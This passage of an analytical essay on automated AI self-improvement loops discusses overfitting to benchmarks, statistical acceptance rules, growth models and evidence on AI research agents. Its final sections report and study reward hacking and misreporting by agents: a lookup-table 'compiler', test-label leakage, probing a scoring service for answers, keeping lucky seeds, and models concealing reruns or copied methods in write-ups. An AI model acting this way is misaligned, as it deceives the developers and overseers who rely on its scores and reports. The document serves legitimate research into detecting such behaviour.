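If a submission doesn't beat the previous best score by the margin η, the leaderboard shows the previous best again, so the contestant learns only that the submission fell short. The best loss can fall by η only so many times before it reaches zero, which limits how much contestants can learn from the leaderboard in total. With a suitable margin, the error on the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if contestants adapt each submission to all the earlier results.

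The reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues propose works on a similar principle. When a result on the training data roughly matches the result on the holdout data, the analyst gets the training result back. When the two disagree, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, and the method allows only a limited number of these answers. The amount of data required grows only logarithmically with the number of questions asked, but much faster with the number of disagreements.

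Applied to AIDE², the Ladder would hide the grades of rejected rewrites. That would protect the benchmark, but the rewriting agent could no longer tell whether a rejected idea had narrowly missed or failed badly. The theory would also guarantee little at this scale. With n = 50 tasks and k = 99 candidates, √(log k / n) is about 0.3, far larger than any gain in the run.

Overfitting is often much milder than these bounds allow. In a real competition with 1,785 scored submissions, Blum and Hardt found that leaderboard errors were generally no larger than chance would explain. They suggest that people who act only on clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Ninety-nine grades therefore need not make a varied benchmark unreliable. The risk increases if a developer runs many loops on the same tasks and pools the results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses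 the equivalent case of a contestant with several accounts, and finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The price of more certainty

The obvious remedy is to grade every agent more often. To compare two agents with *m* grades each, a developer might accept a 5% chance of passing a rewrite that is no better and want an 80% chance of passing one that is better by *d*. The standard formula gives:

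m = 2 · (1.645 + 0.842)² · σ² / d² ≈ 12.4 · σ² / d²

The average gain for the rewrites accepted in AIDE²'s main run was 0.011. With σ at 0.010, confirming a gain of that size takes 11 grades per agent. Each grade takes about two hours, so the eight-day run would have lasted about three months. Confirming a gain of 0.005 takes 50 grades per agent, and the run would have lasted more than a year. Even with that many grades, about five of the 99 rewrites would pass by luck if none were any better.

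Regrading only the apparent winners takes fewer grades. Ten new grades for each of the seven accepted rewrites would have added 70 grades to the original 99. The new grades must replace the first one, because averaging them with it would keep some of the luck in the score. This method doesn't recover good rewrites that were rejected because of an unlucky first grade.

Statistical acceptance rules set how much evidence each rewrite needs. ZayxShawn's rule, PACE, works like a series of bets. It runs the old and new agents on the same tasks and ignores ties. The stake starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.5 each time the new agent wins a task, and is halved each time the old one wins. PACE accepts the rewrite if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new agent is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks. That limit applies to each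 rewrite separately, so false acceptances can still accumulate over a long run.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole run. Where the original Gödel machine demanded a proof, their version (SGM) demands a statistical test, and it divides a total error budget δ among the tests. Test number *k* may pass a rewrite that is no better with a probability of at most αₖ, for instance:

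αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

These allowances never add up to more than δ, so δ also limits the chance that the run accepts even one rewrite that is no improvement. With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the 99th 0.0005%. As the standard rises, real improvements become harder to confirm. For one simple version of the test, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of paired scores is enough to accept a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β:

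n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

An 80% chance of accepting a gain of 0.01 requires about 200,000 pairs at the first test and 450,000 at the 99th. This test needs so many because it assumes nothing about the noise except that scores lie between 0 and 1. Tests that use the observed variation can need far fewer.

In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, a loop adjusted a program for numerical integration. When it accepted changes after a quick check on eight tasks, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of runs. With SGM, this happened in none of 2,000 runs, and the final program solved 77.7% of the tasks instead of 75.8%, but SGM took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing every change at a constant 5% worked as well as SGM here and took slightly fewer evaluations.

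*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several rules in loops that edited an agent's harness for 30 rounds. The table averages the results over three benchmarks and two models. The middle column gives the gain on held-out questions.

| Acceptance rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were not improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever scores better | 23.6 | 45.6% |
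| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0.0 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

Gao and colleagues propose a rule called TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. Its formal guarantee is loose, because the settings they used allow up to 30% of accepted changes to lower the score by ten points or more. The actual results were much better. Both versions of SGM were so strict that they accepted almost no changes.

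Almost half of the changes the greedy rule accepted were useless or harmful, yet it ended only 1.2 points behind TRUST because it also accepted far more of the real improvements (38% to 60%, depending on the setting, compared with 11% to 21% for TRUST). Hu and Tang also found that none of the stricter rules they tested beat the greedy one over whole runs. The candidate with the highest score is often still the best choice, even when its score is much too high. Possibly for the same reason, AIDE² tried more than five proposals, without success, to let the inner agent choose a runner-up or a more robust solution over a narrow winner.

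Fresh data can correct the reported gain without changing how the loop selects instructions. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, and it used a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. The remaining error was as large as a typical gain, so confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

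### Overfitting, reward hacking and lucky seeds

Overfitting by selection and reward hacking both produce a high score without a matching improvement, but a second measurement affects them differently. If an agent won because of a lucky run, its advantage will on average vanish when someone repeats the run with new seeds. If it won because it suits the selection tasks, its advantage will survive new seeds but shrink on new tasks. A script that tampers with the scoring function can pass both checks, and more careful statistics would only strengthen the apparent case for accepting it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no error budget can repair a badly specified objective or an evaluator that has changed.

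Choosing lucky random seeds falls between the two. If an agent runs the same training script with 50 seeds and reports only the best result, that result will on average be 2.2 standard deviations above the script's typical score, by the same arithmetic as for the 99 rewrites. But here the agent itself exploits the noise, and it can do so again on every new task. If the score is supposed to measure a training method, reporting only the best seed is reward hacking, and agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study did it. If the task is to deliver one trained network, trying several seeds is ordinary engineering, because some seeds do produce better networks. The developer then needs to score the chosen network on new data to learn how much of its lead is real.

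## Whether the gains last and compound

The main AIDE² run meets the standard for sustained improvement. A loop can keep finding improvements for a long time without compounding, which also requires each gain to make later gains come faster or take fewer resources.

### A simple model of growth

Let *A* be a system's ability on some scale, and suppose that it grows at this rate:

dA/dt = c · A^p

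The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *p* determines how the pace changes as ability grows. A more able system may be better at making improvements, which raises *p*. But it has already made the easy improvements, so the remaining ones may be harder to find, which lowers *p*. If skill at improving grows as A^a and difficulty grows as A^h, then p = a − h.

Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1, and *c* is 0.1 per week. The table shows how long the system takes to gain each further unit of ability.

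| Exponent *p* | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 3 | From 3 to 4 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15 weeks | 25 weeks | 35 weeks | Slowing |
| 0 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | Steady |
| 1 | 6.9 weeks | 4.1 weeks | 2.9 weeks | Accelerating |
| 2 | 5.0 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 0.8 weeks | Accelerating, with ever shorter doublings |

At p = 1, growth is exponential and ability doubles every 6.9 weeks. Good's intelligence explosion requires p > 1, where each doubling takes less time than the last. At p = 2, the formula reaches infinity after ten weeks, though a real system would first run out of compute or have to wait for its experiments to finish. Gains compound at any p > 0, because each unit of ability comes faster than the last, but when p is between 0 and 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

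In this model, *p* depends on the scale used to measure ability. If a system's ability grows exponentially, the logarithm of its ability grows at a constant rate, so the same history gives p = 1 on one scale and p = 0 on the other. Benchmark scores are an arbitrary scale, usually with a ceiling, so rising scores alone can't show whether a system's gains are compounding. Comparing an old improver directly with a new one is more informative.

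### Seven gains from a fixed rewriter

Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main AIDE² run, so none of the inner agents' gains in research ability went into the next rewrite. In the model, *a* was zero, so *p* could not be positive. The run's gains could not compound through a better improver, although the rewriter had a growing record of past attempts to learn from.

The timing of the accepted rewrites fits this. The gaps between them were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, and no rewrite was accepted in the last 14 steps. The first three gaps average about 12 steps and the last three about 15. Since each rewrite gained roughly 0.011, this looks like the steady case, or a slightly slowing one.

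Six gaps are too few to distinguish these cases. A ceiling on the score could also slow progress even if the improver were getting better. The 14 failures in a row also don't show that the loop could find no more improvements, since it had twice gone 22 steps between successes.

### Putting the new agent in charge

Srikanth and colleagues also ran the direct comparison, which they call the ignition test. They restarted the outer loop from the code of AIDE₄₇, the incumbent halfway through the main run. AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting in three 50-step runs, and the human-built agent did it in three others of the same length. The idea was that a new agent should take over the outer loop only if it runs the loop better than the agent that produced it.

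The average grade of the final incumbents was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇'s average came close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, although the difference in steps could be read as a doubling of speed.

If the final grades of otherwise identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.010, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.010 · √(2/3), or about 0.008. A real advantage of 0.008 would be more than a tenth of the main run's total gain, but no larger than the noise. Reliably detecting an advantage of 0.005 would take about 50 runs with each rewriter. At the pace of the main run, 50 steps take about four days, so the whole comparison would take more than a year of total running time, though much of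 it could happen in parallel.

The improvers may also differ even though their runs ended at similar scores. The second half of the main run was in effect a fourth attempt by the human-built agent to improve AIDE₄₇, and it ended at 0.778, close to the others. If the selection tasks leave little room above 0.78 for an agent running Gemini 3 Flash, a better improver would get there sooner but finish no higher. Speed would then be the more useful comparison, but the difference in speed comes from only two curves, each an average of three runs.

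The test does make it unlikely that AIDE₄₇ is much worse than the human-built agent at improving other agents. About four days of automated rewriting had produced an agent that could replace the human-built one in the outer loop with no obvious loss. Matching the human-built agent does not by itself make improvement accelerate. Even a clear win for AIDE₄₇ would have covered only one generation, and for gains to compound, the agents it produces must in turn be better than it is at improving agents.

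### Improvement skill that transfers

The transfer test in *Hyperagents* is better evidence that a loop can raise *a*, because the evolved meta agents succeeded on a new task where the original meta agent made no progress.

The two results are easier to reconcile given what each new improver had to beat. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept the original meta agent simple to give the search plenty of room. AIDE₄₇ had to beat a product that engineers had worked on for two years. A loop appears able to improve a simple improver, but whether it can improve a good one remains open.

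The evolved hyperagents' advantage over the originals also faded when both kept running. A lasting rise in the rate of progress should have widened the gap, so the advantage looks more like a head start, though scores near a ceiling would converge in either case. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results, from fixed tasks and frozen models, "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

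### Inventing a training method

All of these experiments test whether an agent can improve a harness. A larger question is whether AI systems can do the research that produces better models, since a better model improves every agent built on it. Several groups tested this in 2026 with tasks closer to a whole research project.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI of whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They were asked to develop a new way to train a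 model further after its initial training that would beat a strong existing baseline.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently because Sol copied earlier methods it had access to. The method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains outside the rules of the task, the share fell to 15%.

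Both models also overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. This matters for research speed as well as honesty, because if a person has to check every result, some of the time the agent saved is lost.

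Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and although their training data probably included the SDPO paper, they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it.

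InnovationEval so far covers a single technique, and the comparison is more demanding than the percentages suggest, because SDPO is a published success. Nobody knows how many human teams would have found something as good with the same budget, and many would surely have found nothing. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a strong new method on request, but it does not show that they were worse than a typical researcher.

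### Answering an open research question

The agents in InnovationEval had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without giving it one. They used the research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that doesn't fit its assumptions. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and rented graphics processors to write a paper on each question. An original author then reviewed each of the agent's papers as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

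The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, so poor engineering does not explain the scores. Their early hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

The agents went wrong in interpreting the evidence. Each started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. Both abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours and ended up with their weakest ideas. The agent working on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The agent working on the tabular question tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

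More resources would not have helped, because each agent left about 60% of its budget for model calls unspent. The agents also received criticism from a separate reviewer agent, which saw only the finished draft. It rejected the papers in every round and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The research agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they never reconsidered the study design. The reviewer agent may be able to tell good research from bad, which would make it useful for training better agents. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

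Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections surprised few of them. The agents' engineering did surprise them, because nine of the eleven who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But nearly all the same failures recurred when GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the questions in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, so they were not specific to one model. Developers have released stronger models since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of them.

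Agents have similar difficulties on narrower benchmarks. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives an agent the question behind a published study and checks whether it rediscovers the main finding. Most failures came from planning the research or drawing the conclusion, and fewer from writing or running the code. In *EurekaBench* (2026), agents look for mechanisms that explain a set of observations. The strongest agents rivalled human scientists in predictive accuracy, but their explanations provided much less insight.

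*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment at the start of a project. A model reads 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the one in each pair that it thinks experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. The standard error of Fable 5's score is about 5 points, so its shortfall from the human estimate is real, but its lead over guessing is only about two standard errors. The researchers' preferences are also a debatable standard, since even experienced people often misjudge which projects will work out.

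### The evidence of rapid progress

Inside AI companies, agents already do a large share of daily research work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Citing the same report, Fortune noted that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

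A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026).

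A doubling in seven months is fast, but these are a company's figures about its own products, and they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

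METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of changing tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comes close to directly measuring one step in a compounding process, because a newer model made people faster at work that helps to build the next one. But the study was a pilot with one task, and that task was to improve a number, which is the kind of work agents do best.

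In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to isolate research taste, here meaning skill at designing experiments and interpreting their results. In each of eight open-ended tasks, the model under test chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt at each task served as the comparison.

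The result is a multiplier on computation, so a researcher who reaches the expert's score with half the computing time has a multiplier of 2. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the new trend continued for a year, the multiplier would grow 16-fold, whereas on the old trend it would not quite double.

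When Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, they found no break in the trend, and performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two findings are compatible because a modest rise in results can be a large rise in efficiency. Suppose that doubling the number of experiments adds two points to the final score, as can easily happen once the obvious improvements are gone. A model that finishes four points higher then does as well as the lower-scoring model would with four times the computation.

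The scale problem from the growth model also appears in real data. One measure of the same models shows a sharp acceleration, and the other shows none. Efficiency is the more relevant measure for a laboratory short of computing power, because a better multiplier lets it get more research out of the same machines. The final results are the better measure of whether AI can now make discoveries that it couldn't make before.

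### How both sets of results can be right

Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing the problem as part of research taste, but their benchmark, TasteVal, supplies the problem. METR's participants also started with a clear goal and a score. But in the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what would count as an answer, and they failed at this.

That can't be the whole explanation, because InnovationEval also supplied a score. The standard of comparison also matters. TasteVal compared the models with experts who worked on the same task within a limited run, while InnovationEval compared them with a finished, publishable paper. A model can beat a good researcher over a few days and still fall short of a team's best result from a whole project. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models used in the main InnovationEval and shadow runs, so some of the gap may already have closed.

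Speeding up part of a project also speeds up the whole project by a smaller factor. Suppose that writing code and running experiments takes 70% of a project's time, and choosing questions and judging results takes the other 30%. If agents make the larger part ten times as fast, the project takes 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of its former time, so it goes 2.7 times as fast. If they did that part instantly, the project would still go only 3.3 times as fast. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its own counts of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

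People who doubt that AI research will accelerate soon often cite this arithmetic, but it also supports the worry that research could accelerate suddenly. If agents then became ten times as fast at the remaining 30%, the overall speed-up would jump from 2.7 to 10. In the growth model, *p* can stay low while one slow step limits progress, then rise quickly once agents get faster at that step, and past growth rates would give little warning of the change. How quickly agents improve at judging and planning research may therefore be a better indicator than how much code they write.

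### What people still supply

An experiment at Meta shows in more detail what human direction adds. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for testing other research agents, a set-up they call AutoBenchmark. The agent, running Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, decided what to measure, collected sources, and wrote ten tasks with grading criteria. Two solvers attempted the tasks, one running Muse Spark and the other a weaker model. The agent then revised the benchmark, for ten rounds in all.

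A useful benchmark has to be hard, but an agent can make one hard by making the tasks impossible or the grading wrong. Model judges therefore checked every version for faults, such as answers that had leaked into the files. A version that failed the check could not be the starting point for the next one.

Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave the agent in advance: none, in which case the agent chose its own subject, one sentence of intent, or a detailed specification with a selected list of sources. The table shows the solvers' scores on the best version from each run, where a lower score means a harder version. Claude Opus 5 was not used in the loop. The run without direction is the same in every column.

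| Human direction | Judging rebuttals of peer reviews, Muse Spark | Judging rebuttals of peer reviews, Claude Opus 5 | Avoiding dead-end research ideas, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 65.9 | 84.4 |

The benchmark the agent built alone was almost useless for telling strong agents apart, since Opus 5 scored 98 on it. Detailed direction made the rebuttal benchmark much harder, including for models outside the loop. The single sentence of direction had a less consistent effect, lowering Muse Spark's score by only 6 points but Opus 5's by 15.

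Some of these differences may be due to the topic. The agent without direction chose its own topic, so its scores are not a clean baseline for the other two. The detailed specification also came with a reading list, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the specification from that of the list. Each score comes from a solver's single attempt at each of ten tasks.

A third benchmark, about finding bugs that quietly damage a training run, allowed a cleaner comparison. After five rounds the agent had stalled, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run into two copies with the same agent, subject and sources. One copy carried on alone, and the other got three instructions from a person: give the solver a job that takes several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade by testing how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark scored 88.1 on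 the best version made without the instructions and 64.2 on the best version made with them. The instructions supplied practical knowledge of how to make a test demanding, without changing what the benchmark was meant to measure.

People chose the selection tasks, budgets and private scores for AIDE², and the loop optimised against those choices. As its agents approach the highest scores those tasks allow, better rewrites will stop earning higher scores, and progress will stall however skilled the improver is. The loop will then need a harder benchmark. Agents working alone did not produce one in Meta's experiment, although Li and colleagues expect this to change as models improve. They consider it harder to decide which problems are worth making difficult, and say they don't yet know how to delegate that decision.

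## How experiment loops come to game their scores

A loop that has used up most of the honest improvements its tasks allow can still raise its score by reward hacking. Suppose that early in a run, 20% of an agent's edits raise the score honestly and 1% raise it through a loophole. Hacks then make up about 5% of the edits the agent keeps. If later only 1% of edits raise the score honestly, hacks make up half of the edits it keeps, even though the agent hacks no more often than before.

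A longer run also gives the agent more chances to hit on a loophole. If each edit has a 1% chance of exploiting one, the chance that a run of *n* edits contains at least one hack is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each edit has a 1% chance of introducing a hack, the chance of at least one is about 10% after ten edits and 63% after a hundred. A hack also tends to stay because, as with a lucky score, a legitimate edit then has to beat the inflated result. In the running example, no sensible change to the learning rate could match the gain from training on the public test file.

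The 1% probably rises during a run, since the agent learns a little about the evaluator from each score. Hiding the test data doesn't fully prevent this. Li and colleagues point out that an agent can often read the evaluation code or infer how it works, and then fit its solution to the metric instead of the task.

The harness can select a hack over the agent's own honest work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex, guided by AIDE's tree search, had to write a C compiler. One attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In a later attempt, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" only looked up each program in that table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of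 the hidden ones. AIDE chose this version because it selects by visible score.

### Kinds of hack in research tasks

Li and colleagues sorted the hacks found in AI research runs into eight kinds for a benchmark called HackBench. The first six in the table can occur in almost any task, while the last two depend on how a particular task measures success.

| Kind | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
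| Fabrication | Invents results | Writes files that report a perfect score for a search system |
| Grader hijack | Alters the evaluation code | Makes the grader keep the best random seed instead of the average |
| Label leakage | Uses held-out answers | Adds the test set to the training data, repeated up to ten times |
| Omission | Leaves out bad outcomes | Reports the best checkpoint when the task requires the final one |
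| Synthetic substitution | Swaps in easier data, or an easier model or evaluation | Replaces the required evaluation model with a smaller one |
| Skipping the work | Submits something trivial or recycled | Presents stored predictions from older methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Exploits known properties of the test data | Forces the predictions to match the known balance of classes |
| Measurement exploit | Exploits what the scoring function measures | Returns dummy text in a speed test, raising the speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second |

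Some of these actions are hacks only because of what the task asked for. As with random seeds, choosing the best checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through training) is often legitimate. Even specialists can have trouble telling hacks from legitimate improvements. Li and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. Some agents froze weights or stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. METR needed the human maintainer of the original speed contest to separate these brittle gains from legitimate ones.

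The table doesn't show how often each kind occurs. In early trials, agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, and the hacks that occurred were of only a few types. Li and colleagues therefore had a model insert hacks into existing records of runs. Of the 169 records in HackBench, 128 contain inserted hacks and 41 contain natural ones.

### Nine agents on one alignment problem

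Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, published in April 2026, combined a large research gain with several natural hacks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, started from the problem that people may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, using feedback that is often wrong. They imitated this with two language models. A weak teacher with half a billion parameters labels examples, making mistakes, and a student with 4 billion parameters has to learn from those labels. The score for a training method is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

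PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score when trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if all the labels had been correct.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The agents shared their findings and code, and each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without those directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, but Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

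Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and scored 0.68. Another used the teacher's confidence and the student's own predictions to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong, corrected the labels accordingly, and scored 0.78.

The comparison with the two authors favours the agents, which had far more working time and were free to invent methods. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

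Unlimited scoring also allowed two kinds of hack. In the first, agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, picked the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. In the second, they recovered the correct answers from the scoring service. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the teacher gets 60% right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%. If an agent changes its answer to one question and resubmits, its accuracy rises or falls by 0.001 and its PGR by 0.005, which reveals the correct answer. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, which in this example could add at most 0.025 to the PGR. A limit on submissions suppressed such hacks only when it was as strict as around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

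Agents also found hacks on two other tasks, so Wen and colleagues kept those tasks out of the main search and reserved them for testing. One task was to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. The other was to judge computer programs. Agents worked out which programs came from the same language model and which models tended to be right, or they ran the programs against their own tests. These are sensible ways to find correct answers, but they bypass the weak teacher that the research was meant to learn from. The shortcuts in the data also worked on the separate test sets of harder or different questions, so testing on new data did not expose them.

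The authors had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the honest methods worked elsewhere by applying two from the chat task to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The best method generalized beyond the chat dataset, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline for code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate there.

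Wen and colleagues also tested the label-correcting method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out evaluations, which is within the noise, so the gain of 0.97 on small models has not yet led to a measurable gain on a large one. This is only weak evidence that such methods fail on large models, because the team tried just one method and suspects that its way of asking the model for its opinion was too crude.

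### Gains on the proxy alone

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how often a loop's apparent gains are real. They ran 100-step AIDE-style tree searches with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. In 43 tasks, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one operation on a graphics processor. The public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was how fast a whole neural network trained with that kernel in it. Ten more tasks came from the programming contests in ALE-Bench, where the public score used a few test cases and the private score used all of them.

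An optimization counted as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimizations were hacks. Both figures include runs in which the agent reviewed its own work for signs of hacking. Without that review, the rates were 78.5% for kernels and 44.1% for algorithms. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels (84%) and the lowest on algorithms (33%), so neither task gives a general ranking of models.

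Some of the kernels used real exploits. An agent can make a kernel faster by leaving out calculations needed for training, or by making it work only for the input sizes in the public test. But a genuine improvement can also count as a hack. Suppose a kernel takes 2% of training time and the agent makes it twice as fast. Training then gets only about 1% faster, which a noisy measurement can miss. On the contest problems, a solution may have scored well on the few public cases by luck.

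The gap also widened during the search. On the kernel tasks, the share of hacks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues suggest that early steps find most of the legitimate gains and later ones increasingly exploit the proxy. That fits the arithmetic at the start of this section, but the two figures don't establish it, because they measure only the difference between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain. That difference would rise from 26% to 58% even if 88% of public gains had no matching private gain at every stage, provided the share of tasks with any public gain rose from 30% to 66%. Either way, a developer who runs the loop for longer will collect more false gains.

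### Longer programs

SpecBench applies the same idea to larger pieces of software. It has 30 tasks, from a program that reads data files in the JSON format to a complete operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each required feature separately, and the hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. The reward-hacking gap is:

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

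Zhao and colleagues found that nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap grew with program size. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks were hard and some long ones were easy. Searching for longer didn't close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

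Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together. In one database task, a program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't use columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 in a database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. The added tests gave some agents feedback they had lacked, but other agents probably lacked the skill to make the features work together.

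The measure can count even an honest omission. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier built a C compiler with continuous human guidance, and nobody had optimized the compiler for SpecBench. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted faulty programs it should have rejected. The tests used to develop it had contained only valid programs. On the other hand, a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

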